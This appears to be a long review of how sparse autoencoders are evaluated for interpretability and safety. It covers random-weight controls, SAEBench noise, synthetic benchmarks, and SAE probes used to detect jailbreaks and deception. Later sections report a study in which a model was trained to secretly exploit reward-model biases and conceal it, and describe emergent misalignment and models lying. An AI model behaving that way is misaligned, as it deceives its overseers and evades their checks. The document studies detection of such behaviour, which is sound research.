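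Selecting features that recur across runs can make a dictionary more consistent without making it narrower or sparser. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of many runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. However, this selection is likely to discard features for rare behaviours first, which is a drawback for safety work.

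### Controls with frozen random weights

Korznikov and colleagues tested how much of an SAE's performance depends on learning. They kept parts of the SAE random and compared its scores with those of a fully trained one. They used three controls:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions stay random, while the encoder trains normally.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder weights stay random, while the firing thresholds and the decoder train.
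- Soft-frozen decoder: everything trains, but each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

The main comparison used BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160. For probing, the researchers picked the feature that best separated the two classes in each labelled task and trained a classifier on it. With two classes, guessing would score 0.5. For causal editing, they tested whether an edit could make the model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

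| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Probing, best feature | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Probing, best five features | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

On the fourth measure, automated interpretability, the trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen SAE averaged 0.88. About 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7.

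Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the controls match trained SAEs, but no single control matched the trained SAE on every measure. In their headline figures, the best control for each measure scored 0.87 against the trained SAE's 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which scored only 0.55 on editing, and the 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored 0.66 on probing.

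Across three model layers and two SAE designs, trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance than random controls in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison had only three seeds per SAE, so a non-significant difference is only weak evidence that the two perform equally well.

### How random are the controls?

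The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE overall, but it is far from a random dictionary. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its start can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random start and $u$ is any direction perpendicular to it. Training can choose $u$ freely, so a feature can have a similarity of about 0.6 to a learned concept. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$. Even the best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09.

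Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the probability of any soft-frozen feature being able to point exactly along a given concept is below $10^{-315}$, but a feature can be useful without pointing exactly along a concept.

The researchers also tried tighter limits. At a required similarity of 0.95, which still allows a learned component of 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.69, the probing score to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68. Probing and editing held up fairly well, so a modest learned component seems to be enough for these tests. That is a fair criticism of the tests, but it doesn't show that random directions would do as well.

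The fully frozen controls are more informative, though each leaves half of the SAE free to learn, and trained features clearly beat both. A detector depends on the encoder, so the control for a detection claim is the frozen encoder. Its best single features scored 0.638 on probing, compared with 0.721 for the trained SAE. Steering adds a decoder direction to the model's activations, so the natural control for a steering claim is the frozen decoder, which scored 0.554 on editing, compared with 0.720 for the trained SAE. The frozen decoder's directions weren't fully independent of the model, because the researchers drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations.

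An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5 on the editing test, because the test averages whether the intended fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same. One control on Llama-3-8B had an explained variance of zero and probing accuracy at chance, but still scored 0.485 on editing. The trained SAE scored only 0.527. Close scores on that model mainly show that none of the SAEs could edit it well. On Gemma-2-2B, the frozen decoder's 0.554 may likewise be only slightly better than doing nothing.

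Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves, and part of the criticism holds. With 73,728 random detectors to choose from, some will fit almost any labelled task by chance. A team that searches a dictionary for its best deception feature should run the same search on a frozen-encoder SAE. If the trained feature reaches 72% accuracy and the best random one reaches 64%, only the eight-point difference is evidence for a learned detector, not the full 22 points above guessing.

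### SAEs trained on untrained models

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers that still had their random starting weights. They found that the features could still receive plausible automatic descriptions.

A random network has learned nothing about language, so its readable features must come from the text or from the model's architecture. A likely explanation is that the network still passes on information about which words it received. An SAE can then learn a feature for a particular word, and a description of that feature will correctly predict where it fires.

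Gerasimov and colleagues repeated this control with GPT-2 and also measured recurrence. Some SAEs trained on the random model had high interpretability scores, but their share of stable features collapsed over a wide range of similarity cutoffs, while a large share remained stable on the trained model. Recurrence therefore revealed a difference that the interpretability scores did not, at least in this one small model.

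A safety team could apply the same control to its labelled examples by training an SAE on a randomly initialised copy of its model and finding the feature that best separates lies from honest answers. If that feature does nearly as well as the deception feature from the trained model, the lies and honest answers probably differ in wording, and the team needs better examples before it can claim to have found a deception detector.

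## How reliable the standard benchmarks are

The probing, editing and interpretability scores in the comparison with random controls come from SAEBench, the suite that most researchers use to compare SAE designs. SAEs often differ by only a few hundredths on these tests. Before relying on such a difference, a reader needs to know whether it exceeds the test's noise and whether a higher score means a better dictionary.

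### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen and colleagues put eight tests in the suite:

- Loss recovered: how well the model predicts text with the reconstruction in place.
- Automated interpretability: a language model describes a feature, for example as "names of bridges", and a judge uses the description to predict which new passages activate it.
- Sparse probing: a classifier that sees only the best one, two or five features has to decide, for example, whether a biography describes a nurse.
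- Absorption: the first-letter test, in a version that also counts partial absorption.
- RAVEL: the causal editing test, for example moving Paris to Japan but keeping its language French.
- Unlearning: whether turning down features for biology makes the model fail questions about dangerous biology but still pass ones about US history.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR): a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it partly learns gender. The test deletes the features most associated with gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions.
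- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP): deleting the features that matter most to a classifier for dentists should harm that classifier and leave the ones for architects and accountants alone.

The SCR score is the share of the bias that the deletion repairs:

$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{A_{\mathrm{deleted}} - A_{\mathrm{biased}}}{A_{\mathrm{unbiased}} - A_{\mathrm{biased}}}$$

Each $A$ is a classifier's accuracy on test data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. If the biased classifier gets 70%, an unbiased one gets 90%, and deleting the gender features raises the biased classifier to 76%, the score is 0.3. SCR and TPP scores both depend on how many features the researcher deletes, from a handful to 500.

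Karvonen and colleagues ran the suite on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Their main finding was that better reconstruction at a given sparsity, the usual sign of progress, did not reliably lead to better results on the other tests. At typical L0s on Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Wider dictionaries generally scored higher on interpretability, but most designs scored lower on SCR as their dictionaries widened.

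The pattern also depends on the language model. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions too weakly for the test to work.

### Noise on a fixed SAE

Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, audited six of its evaluations in 2026 and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them, SCR and TPP. The audit did not cover absorption or unlearning. If that conclusion is right, Matryoshka has three wins rather than five.

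Its first part measured noise. Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE, a 65k Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and changed only the random seed of the test. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, the smallest reliable difference between two SAEs with one run each is

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for noise in both scores. The value of $t$ is 2.78 rather than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$. Two equally good SAEs would differ by more than this threshold about 5% of the time.

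| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Original sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Original sparse probing, 5 features | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
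| RAVEL, intended change only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 features deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 deleted | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 deleted | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The sae-probes test is a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. For Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) with 50 features deleted, the smallest reliable difference in score is nearly as large as the score.

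A large relative difference between two TPP scores can still be too small to be decisive. In Chanin's tables, with 10 features deleted (the standard setting), a 16k Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.037 and the 65k one scored 0.025. A paper could truthfully report that the narrower SAE did 48% better, but the gap is only 0.012. Because the standard deviation is 0.010, the gap would have to be at least 0.039 to be decisive with one run each.

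These two scores are in fact averages over five runs, which lowers the bar. With $S$ runs of each SAE, the smallest reliable difference is

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$$

The audit puts this at roughly $1.6s$ for three runs and $1.0s$ for five, but the formula gives about $2.3s$ and $1.5s$. The error changes the result here, because the 16k SAE would win with a threshold of 0.010 ($1.0s$) but only ties with the correct threshold of 0.015 ($1.5s$). The SAEBench team's published score for the same 16k SAE is 0.025, which is also what the 65k SAE scored.

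More runs can't make up for a narrow choice of tasks. On the five datasets of the original sparse probing benchmark, the 16k SAE led by 0.034 over five runs when probing with one feature, far more than noise would explain. On the 113 datasets of sae-probes, both SAEs scored 0.763, so the lead was specific to the original five datasets.

RAVEL's overall score varies much less between runs than the two scores it averages. One measures whether the intended change is made, and the other measures whether other facts are left alone. Each has a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, but their average varies by only 0.001, because runs that change the intended fact more often also disturb other facts more often. A safety team that cares about side effects needs the second score by itself, and a single run can't resolve differences in that score smaller than about 0.07.

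All of these thresholds apply to comparisons between two particular SAEs. A comparison between two SAE designs also has to allow for random variation between training runs. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports scores for SAEs trained from five seeds on rescaled activations from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Across seeds, the standard deviation of the sae-probes score with five features was 0.002, no larger than the test noise. For RAVEL's overall score it was 0.009, nine times the test noise, which would raise the smallest reliable difference from 0.004 to about 0.035. By that standard, the soft-frozen control's lead over the trained SAE on causal editing (0.728 against 0.720) is too small to be reliable.

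### Scores that fall during training

A quality score should not go down as an SAE learns. To check whether the standard benchmarks meet this requirement, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and ran the suite on checkpoints from each run. Reconstruction, both kinds of probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's overall score all improved, but SCR and TPP with 500 features deleted fell for all four SAEs.

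Results were mixed with fewer deletions. TPP rose for every SAE when the test deleted 10 features or fewer, and fell for every SAE when it deleted 50 or more. SCR with 10 deletions fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

The decline doesn't support Chanin's reading that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. The slopes leave out the first 100 million tokens, and a random dictionary with a matched L0 scored about zero on both tests with 10 deletions.

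The decline in SCR and TPP scores could also be partly because the dictionary really does isolate concepts less well. In some of the data experiments, absorption got worse with more training data, and a concept spread over more features is harder to remove by deleting a fixed number of them. There is no way to determine on a real language model whether this explains the decline.

The checkpoints can also be used to test how well each score distinguishes between SAEs. Chanin divided each score's spread across the four SAEs by its variation between checkpoints of the same SAE. The ratio was 14 for explained variance, 5 to 7 for sae-probes, 1.8 for automated interpretability and 1 or less for the two parts of RAVEL. Explained variance therefore distinguishes between SAEs best, but it is the least informative of these scores about what features mean.

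Most researchers compare SAEs that are much more alike than these, so Chanin also trained four variants of one Matryoshka design that differed in a single setting, with three seeds each. The variant accounted for a clearly detectable share of the variation in only 7 of 34 scores: three measures of reconstruction, the share of live features, sae-probes with one or five features, and RAVEL's overall score. On nine scores, including SCR with 10 deletions, a different variant scored best with each seed. If the best variant were random for each seed, this would happen on about 13 of the 34 scores. The variants' rankings on different tests were also almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four very different SAEs.

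### A benchmark with known concepts

*SynthSAEBench* supplies the right answers that a language model lacks. Its artificial activations are sums of known directions:

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{16{,}384} c_i\,d_i + b, \qquad c_i = z_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i\,\varepsilon_i)$$

Each $d_i$ is a nearly random direction in 768 dimensions, and $b$ is a constant. The switch $z_i$ is 1 when concept $i$ is present and 0 otherwise. The rest of the formula gives the concept's strength, drawn from a normal distribution with negative values set to zero.

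The switches imitate several things that make language hard. About two-thirds of the concepts are arranged in 128 trees, where a concept such as "golden retriever" can be present only if "dog" is, and two children of the same parent can't be present together. The stronger a parent is, the stronger its children are. Some concepts also tend to occur together across trees. Concept frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies do. The SAEs are deliberately too narrow to cover all the concepts.

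Several results from real models reappear in this setting. Matryoshka SAEs have the best features despite mediocre reconstruction, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform almost equally well. Matching pursuit SAEs, which subtract each chosen feature's contribution before choosing the next, reconstruct best but have poor features. Representing the concepts in fewer dimensions improved these SAEs' reconstruction but made their features worse, apparently because the SAEs used the accidental overlap between directions.

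This resemblance is encouraging but slightly circular as support for an audit of SAEBench, since some of the results it reproduces came from SAEBench. The data also relies on the assumption that every concept is a straight direction. Its rarest concepts have a base frequency of one in 2,000 activations, so it can't be used to test any score on misbehaviour that is thousands of times rarer.

Chanin ran artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP on 35 SAEs for this data, covering five designs and seven L0s. The measure of true quality pairs each SAE direction with one true direction and averages the pairs' cosine similarities. The table shows how well each benchmark's ranking of the 35 SAEs agreed with their ranking by this measure, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

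| Benchmark | Few features | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for one concept (1, 4 or 16 features) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing for combinations of concepts, some too rare for the SAE (1, 4 or 16) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 deleted) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 deleted) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

With 500 deletions, SCR tends to score the worse SAE higher. This weakens the case that SCR's decline during training is a real warning, although average similarity to the true directions is not quite the same as keeping concepts separate.

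With 10 deletions, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, though the score looks respectable when that dictionary is left out. The perfect dictionary was made from the true directions and given the exact strength of each concept. A researcher who kept improving a design by this score could therefore move it further from the perfect dictionary.

TPP scores at the standard setting have no relation to true quality. The rankings correlated better with true quality (0.42) on concepts intended as a control, which were too rare for the SAEs to be expected to represent. With 500 deletions, TPP scores correlated fairly well with the quality of the directions but negatively (−0.49) with how accurately the features fired.

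Chanin repeated the exercise on three altered versions of the data, and SCR's rank correlation with true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Each version had only five trained SAEs, which makes a rank correlation very unstable, so the wide range is weaker evidence against SCR than it seems.

Without SCR and TPP, Matryoshka SAEs still lead, based on their results on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing, and on the artificial data, where the quality of their features can be checked directly.

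### The ceiling on probing

Sparse probing, the most trustworthy of the audited tests, can give near-perfect scores to SAEs whose features are far from the true directions. When the classifier could use 16 features to detect a single concept, its accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE. The average cosine similarity between these SAEs' features and the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, equivalent to angles of 56 to 38 degrees, so even the best SAE was well short of correct.

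The classifier can reach 0.99 with poor features because it sets its own weights and cutoff. If the best feature for a concept also responds to a second concept, the classifier can use another feature that tracks the second concept to cancel the unwanted response. The score therefore shows only that the information is somewhere in the 16 features, and a team that plans to monitor one feature needs much stronger evidence. Combinations of concepts were harder to detect and left more room for scores to differ between good and bad SAEs, which probably explains why those scores tracked true quality better.

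On Gemma-2-2B, a random dictionary with a matched L0 scored 0.745 on a reduced version of sae-probes, while the real SAE scored 0.881. Without this random baseline, a reader could easily mistake 0.745 for the score of a weak but working dictionary.

Chanin also shuffled the decoder of the real SAE, so that every feature kept its firing pattern but received another feature's direction. The two probing scores and the automated interpretability score stayed the same within noise, while RAVEL's overall score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Those first three scores depend only on when features fire, so a high score on them is not evidence that the directions are right for changing the model's behaviour.

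### Rereading the results on training data

The thresholds affect how to interpret the comparison of SAEs trained on 5 to 500 million tokens. Scores on SCR, RAVEL and automated interpretability rose and fell as training data increased, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that effective interventions don't require consistently more data.

Each amount of data requires a separately trained SAE, so chance differences in training and noise in the test both affect the scores. Changes of less than about 0.035 in RAVEL's overall score are therefore uninformative, as are changes in SCR of less than 0.03 to 0.09, depending on the number of deletions. Some of the observed changes may be larger than this, but noise would produce a zigzag even if the amount of data had no effect, or a modest, steady one.

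They also describe TPP as remarkably insensitive to the amount of data, but TPP may be unable to detect a difference. On the 65k Gemma Scope SAE, TPP with 20 deletions averaged 0.045 with a standard deviation of 0.016, so the smallest reliable difference is 0.063, which is larger than the average score itself. If TPP was similarly low and noisy for their SAEs, the scores would probably have looked flat even if the amount of data mattered.

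The cases in which a small-data SAE beat the 500-million-token one on SCR are no reason to train on less data, because SCR often falls during training and gives worse dictionaries higher scores when the number of deletions is large. The early levelling-off of loss recovered and the steady rise in matched features do not depend on these tests.

### How automated explanations are scored

Automated interpretability is the score closest to how people choose features, since they usually search feature descriptions. SAEBench computes it for 1,000 randomly chosen live features. A language model writes a description of each feature from passages on which it fires strongly and a sample on which it fires more weakly, with the firing tokens marked. A judge then gets the description and 14 unmarked passages of 128 tokens: two on which the feature fires most strongly, two sampled in proportion to activation,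 and ten chosen at random. The score is the judge's accuracy at predicting which passages activate the feature.

A judge that always answered "no" would score 0.71 (10 out of 14) if the feature fired on none of the random passages. In Chanin's audit, the random dictionary scored 0.69 and the real one 0.79, so the useful part of the scale is much narrower than it appears.

The average over 1,000 features is quite stable, but a safety team usually cares about one feature, and one wrong answer out of 14 moves that feature's score by 0.07. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how consistent individual scores are. They used about 250 features at a time from SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model, and four ways of scoring a description:

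- Simulation: a language model predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token, and the score is the correlation with the truth.
- Detection: a language model predicts which passages activate the feature, much as in SAEBench.
- Fuzzing: a language model judges whether the marked tokens in a passage are really the ones on which the feature fires.
- Purity: a language model labels passages by how well they fit the description, and the score is high if the feature fires most strongly on the ones that fit.

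They then repeated the scoring with a fresh random draw of example passages and calculated what share of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. The share for detection was 18% on Pythia and 7% on Apertus, and for simulation and purity it was about zero. For every method except fuzzing, which had other problems, the ten best-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Detection was more consistent when a different model wrote the descriptions, at 75% and 85%.

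The shares may be low partly because the features were about equally easy to describe, leaving few lasting differences to find. Either way, a single scoring run isn't enough to pick the "most interpretable" deception feature. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the random draw and reporting how well the results agree, which takes little extra work.

Even a perfectly stable score would reflect almost nothing about how many cases a feature misses. Suppose a collection of a million passages contains 1,000 in which someone lies, and a feature fires on 300 of those and on nothing else. The description "someone is lying" fits the four test passages on which the feature fires, so the judge gets them right. The ten random passages have only about a 0.7% chance of including one of the 700 missed lies. The feature would get a perfect score on more than 99% of test sets while missing 70%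 of the lies, and a missed lie in the test set would lower the score only to 0.93.

Misses are also hard to detect when a concept is common, but for a different reason. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a "starts with S" feature that fires on 95% of the words that begin with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. Almost any 128-token passage contains several such words, so the feature fires at least once and the judge's "yes" counts as correct, regardless of which words the feature missed.

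To measure misses, a team has to choose passages that contain the concept, whether or not the feature fires on them. The feature in the example would fire on about 30 of 100 labelled lies, which would put its true catch rate between about 22% and 40%.

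## Dictionary features as detectors and audit tools

A safety team can test an SAE on the task they have in mind instead of relying on general benchmarks. If the team can describe a behaviour and collect examples of it, the task is detection. Linear probes are the standard alternative for detection, and they have mostly outperformed SAEs. The task is an audit when nobody knows yet what is wrong with the model, so there are no examples to train a probe on. SAEs have done better in audits than at detection, but newer tools now compete with them.

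### Harmful requests under new jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which built Gemma Scope, ran the best-known detection test in 2025. They tried to detect harmful intent, meaning that a user asks a chat model for help doing harm. Users often disguise such requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. The team counted a request as harmful even if a jailbreak got the model to comply.

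People keep inventing jailbreaks, so a detector has to work on ones it has never seen. The researchers trained on 4,046 prompts with four jailbreaks. Three told the model to play a character, and the fourth added a string of machine-generated nonsense. They tested on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with two new jailbreaks. Some harmless prompts were also disguised, including ones that quoted a harmful request but only asked the model to repeat it in capital letters.

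All the detectors used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The baseline was a linear probe, which can use every dimension of the activation, while the other detectors could use only one SAE feature or at most a few dozen. The score was AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

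The SAE probes did worse than the linear probe on new jailbreaks. The researchers had expected them to do better, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should have less room to learn accidental patterns. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could fit the training set, and probes with roughly 5 to 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

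Part of the problem was that the SAE had discarded relevant information. A linear probe trained on the full Gemma Scope reconstruction scored 0.002 below the ordinary probe on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 below it on unfamiliar ones. If these figures are differences in AUROC, the reconstruction probe ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one in 20 unfamiliar pairs, compared with one in 1,000 for the ordinary probe. A team that tested the reconstruction only on familiar prompts would have seen almost no loss.

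The SAEs' training text explained some of the gap to the linear probe. Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model were trained on web-style text in chat format, not on the model's own conversations. Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs on real chat data and continued training the old ones on it. Both approaches worked about equally well, and continued training closed about half the gap. Adding the harmful prompts to the SAE's training data made no significant difference.

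The team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research because of several disappointing results, including other groups' work on steering and on removing dangerous knowledge. It still recommended SAEs for exploring puzzling behaviour. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a broader change in the team's work, from reverse-engineering models to solving specific safety problems.

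### A comparison on 113 tasks

Harmful intent might simply be a bad task for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with standard methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline ran on the front page. The sae-probes score is based on these tasks. The main tests used Gemma-2-9B.

A researcher who tries many dictionaries and reports the best one can easily get a good result by luck. To prevent this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose detectors as a practitioner would. For each task, they picked whichever of five standard methods had the best validation score and recorded its score on separate test data. They then added SAE probes to the options and chose again. This time they picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

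They also made the tasks harder, since SAE features might help most when labels are scarce or unreliable. Some runs had as few as two training examples, some had 19 examples of one class for each example of the other, and some had up to half of the labels flipped at random. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression.

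In one of the eight tasks, the researchers trained detectors to recognise the phrase "living room" in English sentences, then tested them on French translations. A feature described as firing on mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Its description did not mention this. A deception feature chosen on English transcripts could have the same gap, so a team should test it in every language the model will use.

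Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting misuse of biology. Those probes used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they tried the highest activation on a random selection of their tasks, the SAE probes won much more often. They then gave the baselines a way to use the whole prompt as well:

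$$\text{score} = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(x_t\cdot v), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{\,x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{\,x_s\cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $v$ is an ordinary probe direction, and $q$ is a second learned direction that determines how much weight each token gets.

| SAE probe | Baseline | Tasks the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest activation in the prompt | Last token | 19.6% |
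| Either of the two | Last token or weighted tokens | 8.7% |

More than half of the apparent advantage disappeared once the baseline was equally well designed. (The percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 tasks, so they depend on small numbers.)

The study also found that probes did better when the SAE had a higher L0, which fits the earlier evidence that sparse dictionaries make poor detectors. The SAE's width made little difference. Newer SAE designs did slightly better than older ones, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

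### Is the SAE at fault?

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, responded to the DeepMind results by arguing that such tests are weaker evidence about SAEs than they seem. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts. Even if a dictionary listed a model's concepts perfectly, a probe limited to a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe.

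Smith and colleagues partly agree. They write that they are now less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat linear probes on unfamiliar data. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, since it depends on what the people labelling the data count as harmful.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, answered that he would have been satisfied if SAE probes had come close. He thinks a large gap suggests that the SAE failed to find the right concept or that the model has no such concept, and in either case SAEs didn't help with a task that matters.

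Marks's objection undermines the comparison of sparse probes with ordinary ones, but not the result for the probe on the SAE's reconstruction. That probe wasn't limited to a few concepts, because it could use everything the SAE had kept. It still did worse on new jailbreaks, so the loss must come from the SAE.

Marks thinks a fairer test would let someone read the features and remove the irrelevant ones, because that uses what the features mean. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a version of this in which a language model ranked eight features by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the score on unfamiliar data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. Both gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the change of data, so irrelevant features were not the main problem; the relevant ones were too narrow.

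He expects interpretability to help most where no labelled data can isolate what an overseer cares about. For example, a model might tell people what it believes or what they will accept as correct. If labellers can't tell these apart, researchers can't use their labels to train a probe that does, but a feature learned without labels might still separate the two. Another participant in the exchange doubted that this would come up often if researchers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

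### Features labelled "deception"

The few tests on deception fit the same pattern. Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, also found that linear probes worked better than SAE probes. In the comparison on Gemma-2-27B, SAE features brought no clear improvement.

In the party game described earlier, features with deception labels mostly stayed inactive while the models lied. DeLeeuw and colleagues ran a second test, on insider trading, in which they ignored the labels and looked at the overall pattern of feature activity. In plots of these patterns, deceptive and compliant answers formed separate groups. Such a plot is weaker evidence than a score on new examples, because the two kinds of answer may just use different words. But it suggests that a dictionary can hold relevant information even when no feature with the right label fires.

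Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picked out places in Italy with a score of 0.989 but had the wrong automatic description, "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone searching the descriptions for Italy would have missed it. Choosing a deception feature by its activity on labelled lies and honest answers is therefore safer than choosing it by its description.

This weakens the case for using SAE features as deception detectors. A team with enough labelled lies to choose a feature properly can also train a linear probe on them, and the probe will usually work better. Good results on ordinary inputs don't show that either detector would withstand deliberate attempts to evade it.

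### Flaws in the data

SAEs have a clearer advantage when nobody knows what to label. In an early version of Smith and colleagues' test data, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to fire on question marks. They checked the prompts and found that the harmful ones were all instructions and only the harmless set contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by detecting questions.

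They removed this difference and others like it before comparing the methods. The linear probe would presumably have learned the same shortcuts, so cleaning the data with SAEs probably helped the probe win.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar problem in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, including many that CoLA labels as grammatical. To check, they had three language models classify 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from CoLA's label on 25% of them. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was considerably more accurate than a linear probe trained on CoLA's labels.

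In another dataset, which mixed human and ChatGPT text, a feature that distinguished the two well fired mainly on punctuation. The researchers confirmed that the ChatGPT passages were more likely to end in a full stop.

They then found both flaws without an SAE. Most of the sentences that a linear probe classified as ungrammatical but that were labeled grammatical in CoLA really were ungrammatical. When they ran the probe for ChatGPT text over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. The SAE was still useful because it breaks a difference between two sets of text into separate features, while a probe combines everything into one direction.

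### An audit with a planted answer

A harder test is to find something that a model has learned to hide. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a secret goal and had four teams look for it. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which are the systems that score a model's answers during training. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes and avoided telling people to see a doctor.

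Three of the four teams found the hidden goal, using SAE features, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find it. The researchers had planted the goal themselves, which gave them an unusually strong check on the teams' findings.

The audit doesn't show that SAEs were necessary. Marks himself notes that semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning rather than exact words, was a good alternative. In later research, AI agents replaced the human teams. They succeeded with an SAE trained on the model's own data, including the invented documents, but failed with one not trained on those documents (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

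The SAE may therefore have worked largely as an elaborate way to search the training data. In a real audit, there may be no document that describes the hidden goal, because the model could have learned it gradually through rewards. An SAE trained on ordinary text might then have no feature for that goal.

### Persona features

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used an SAE to investigate emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow fault leads to general misbehaviour. Researchers had already noticed that when GPT-4o was fine-tuned on insecure code, it also started giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

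The researchers compared each SAE feature's activity before and after the extra training and examined those whose activity had risen most. One, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, fired on quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. This suggested that the training had made the model more likely to answer as such a character would.

The paper supports this reading with two results that don't depend on the feature's label. The feature's activity helped predict which retrained models would misbehave, and steering with the feature could increase or reduce the misbehaviour. These results are much better evidence than a list of passages on which the feature fires.

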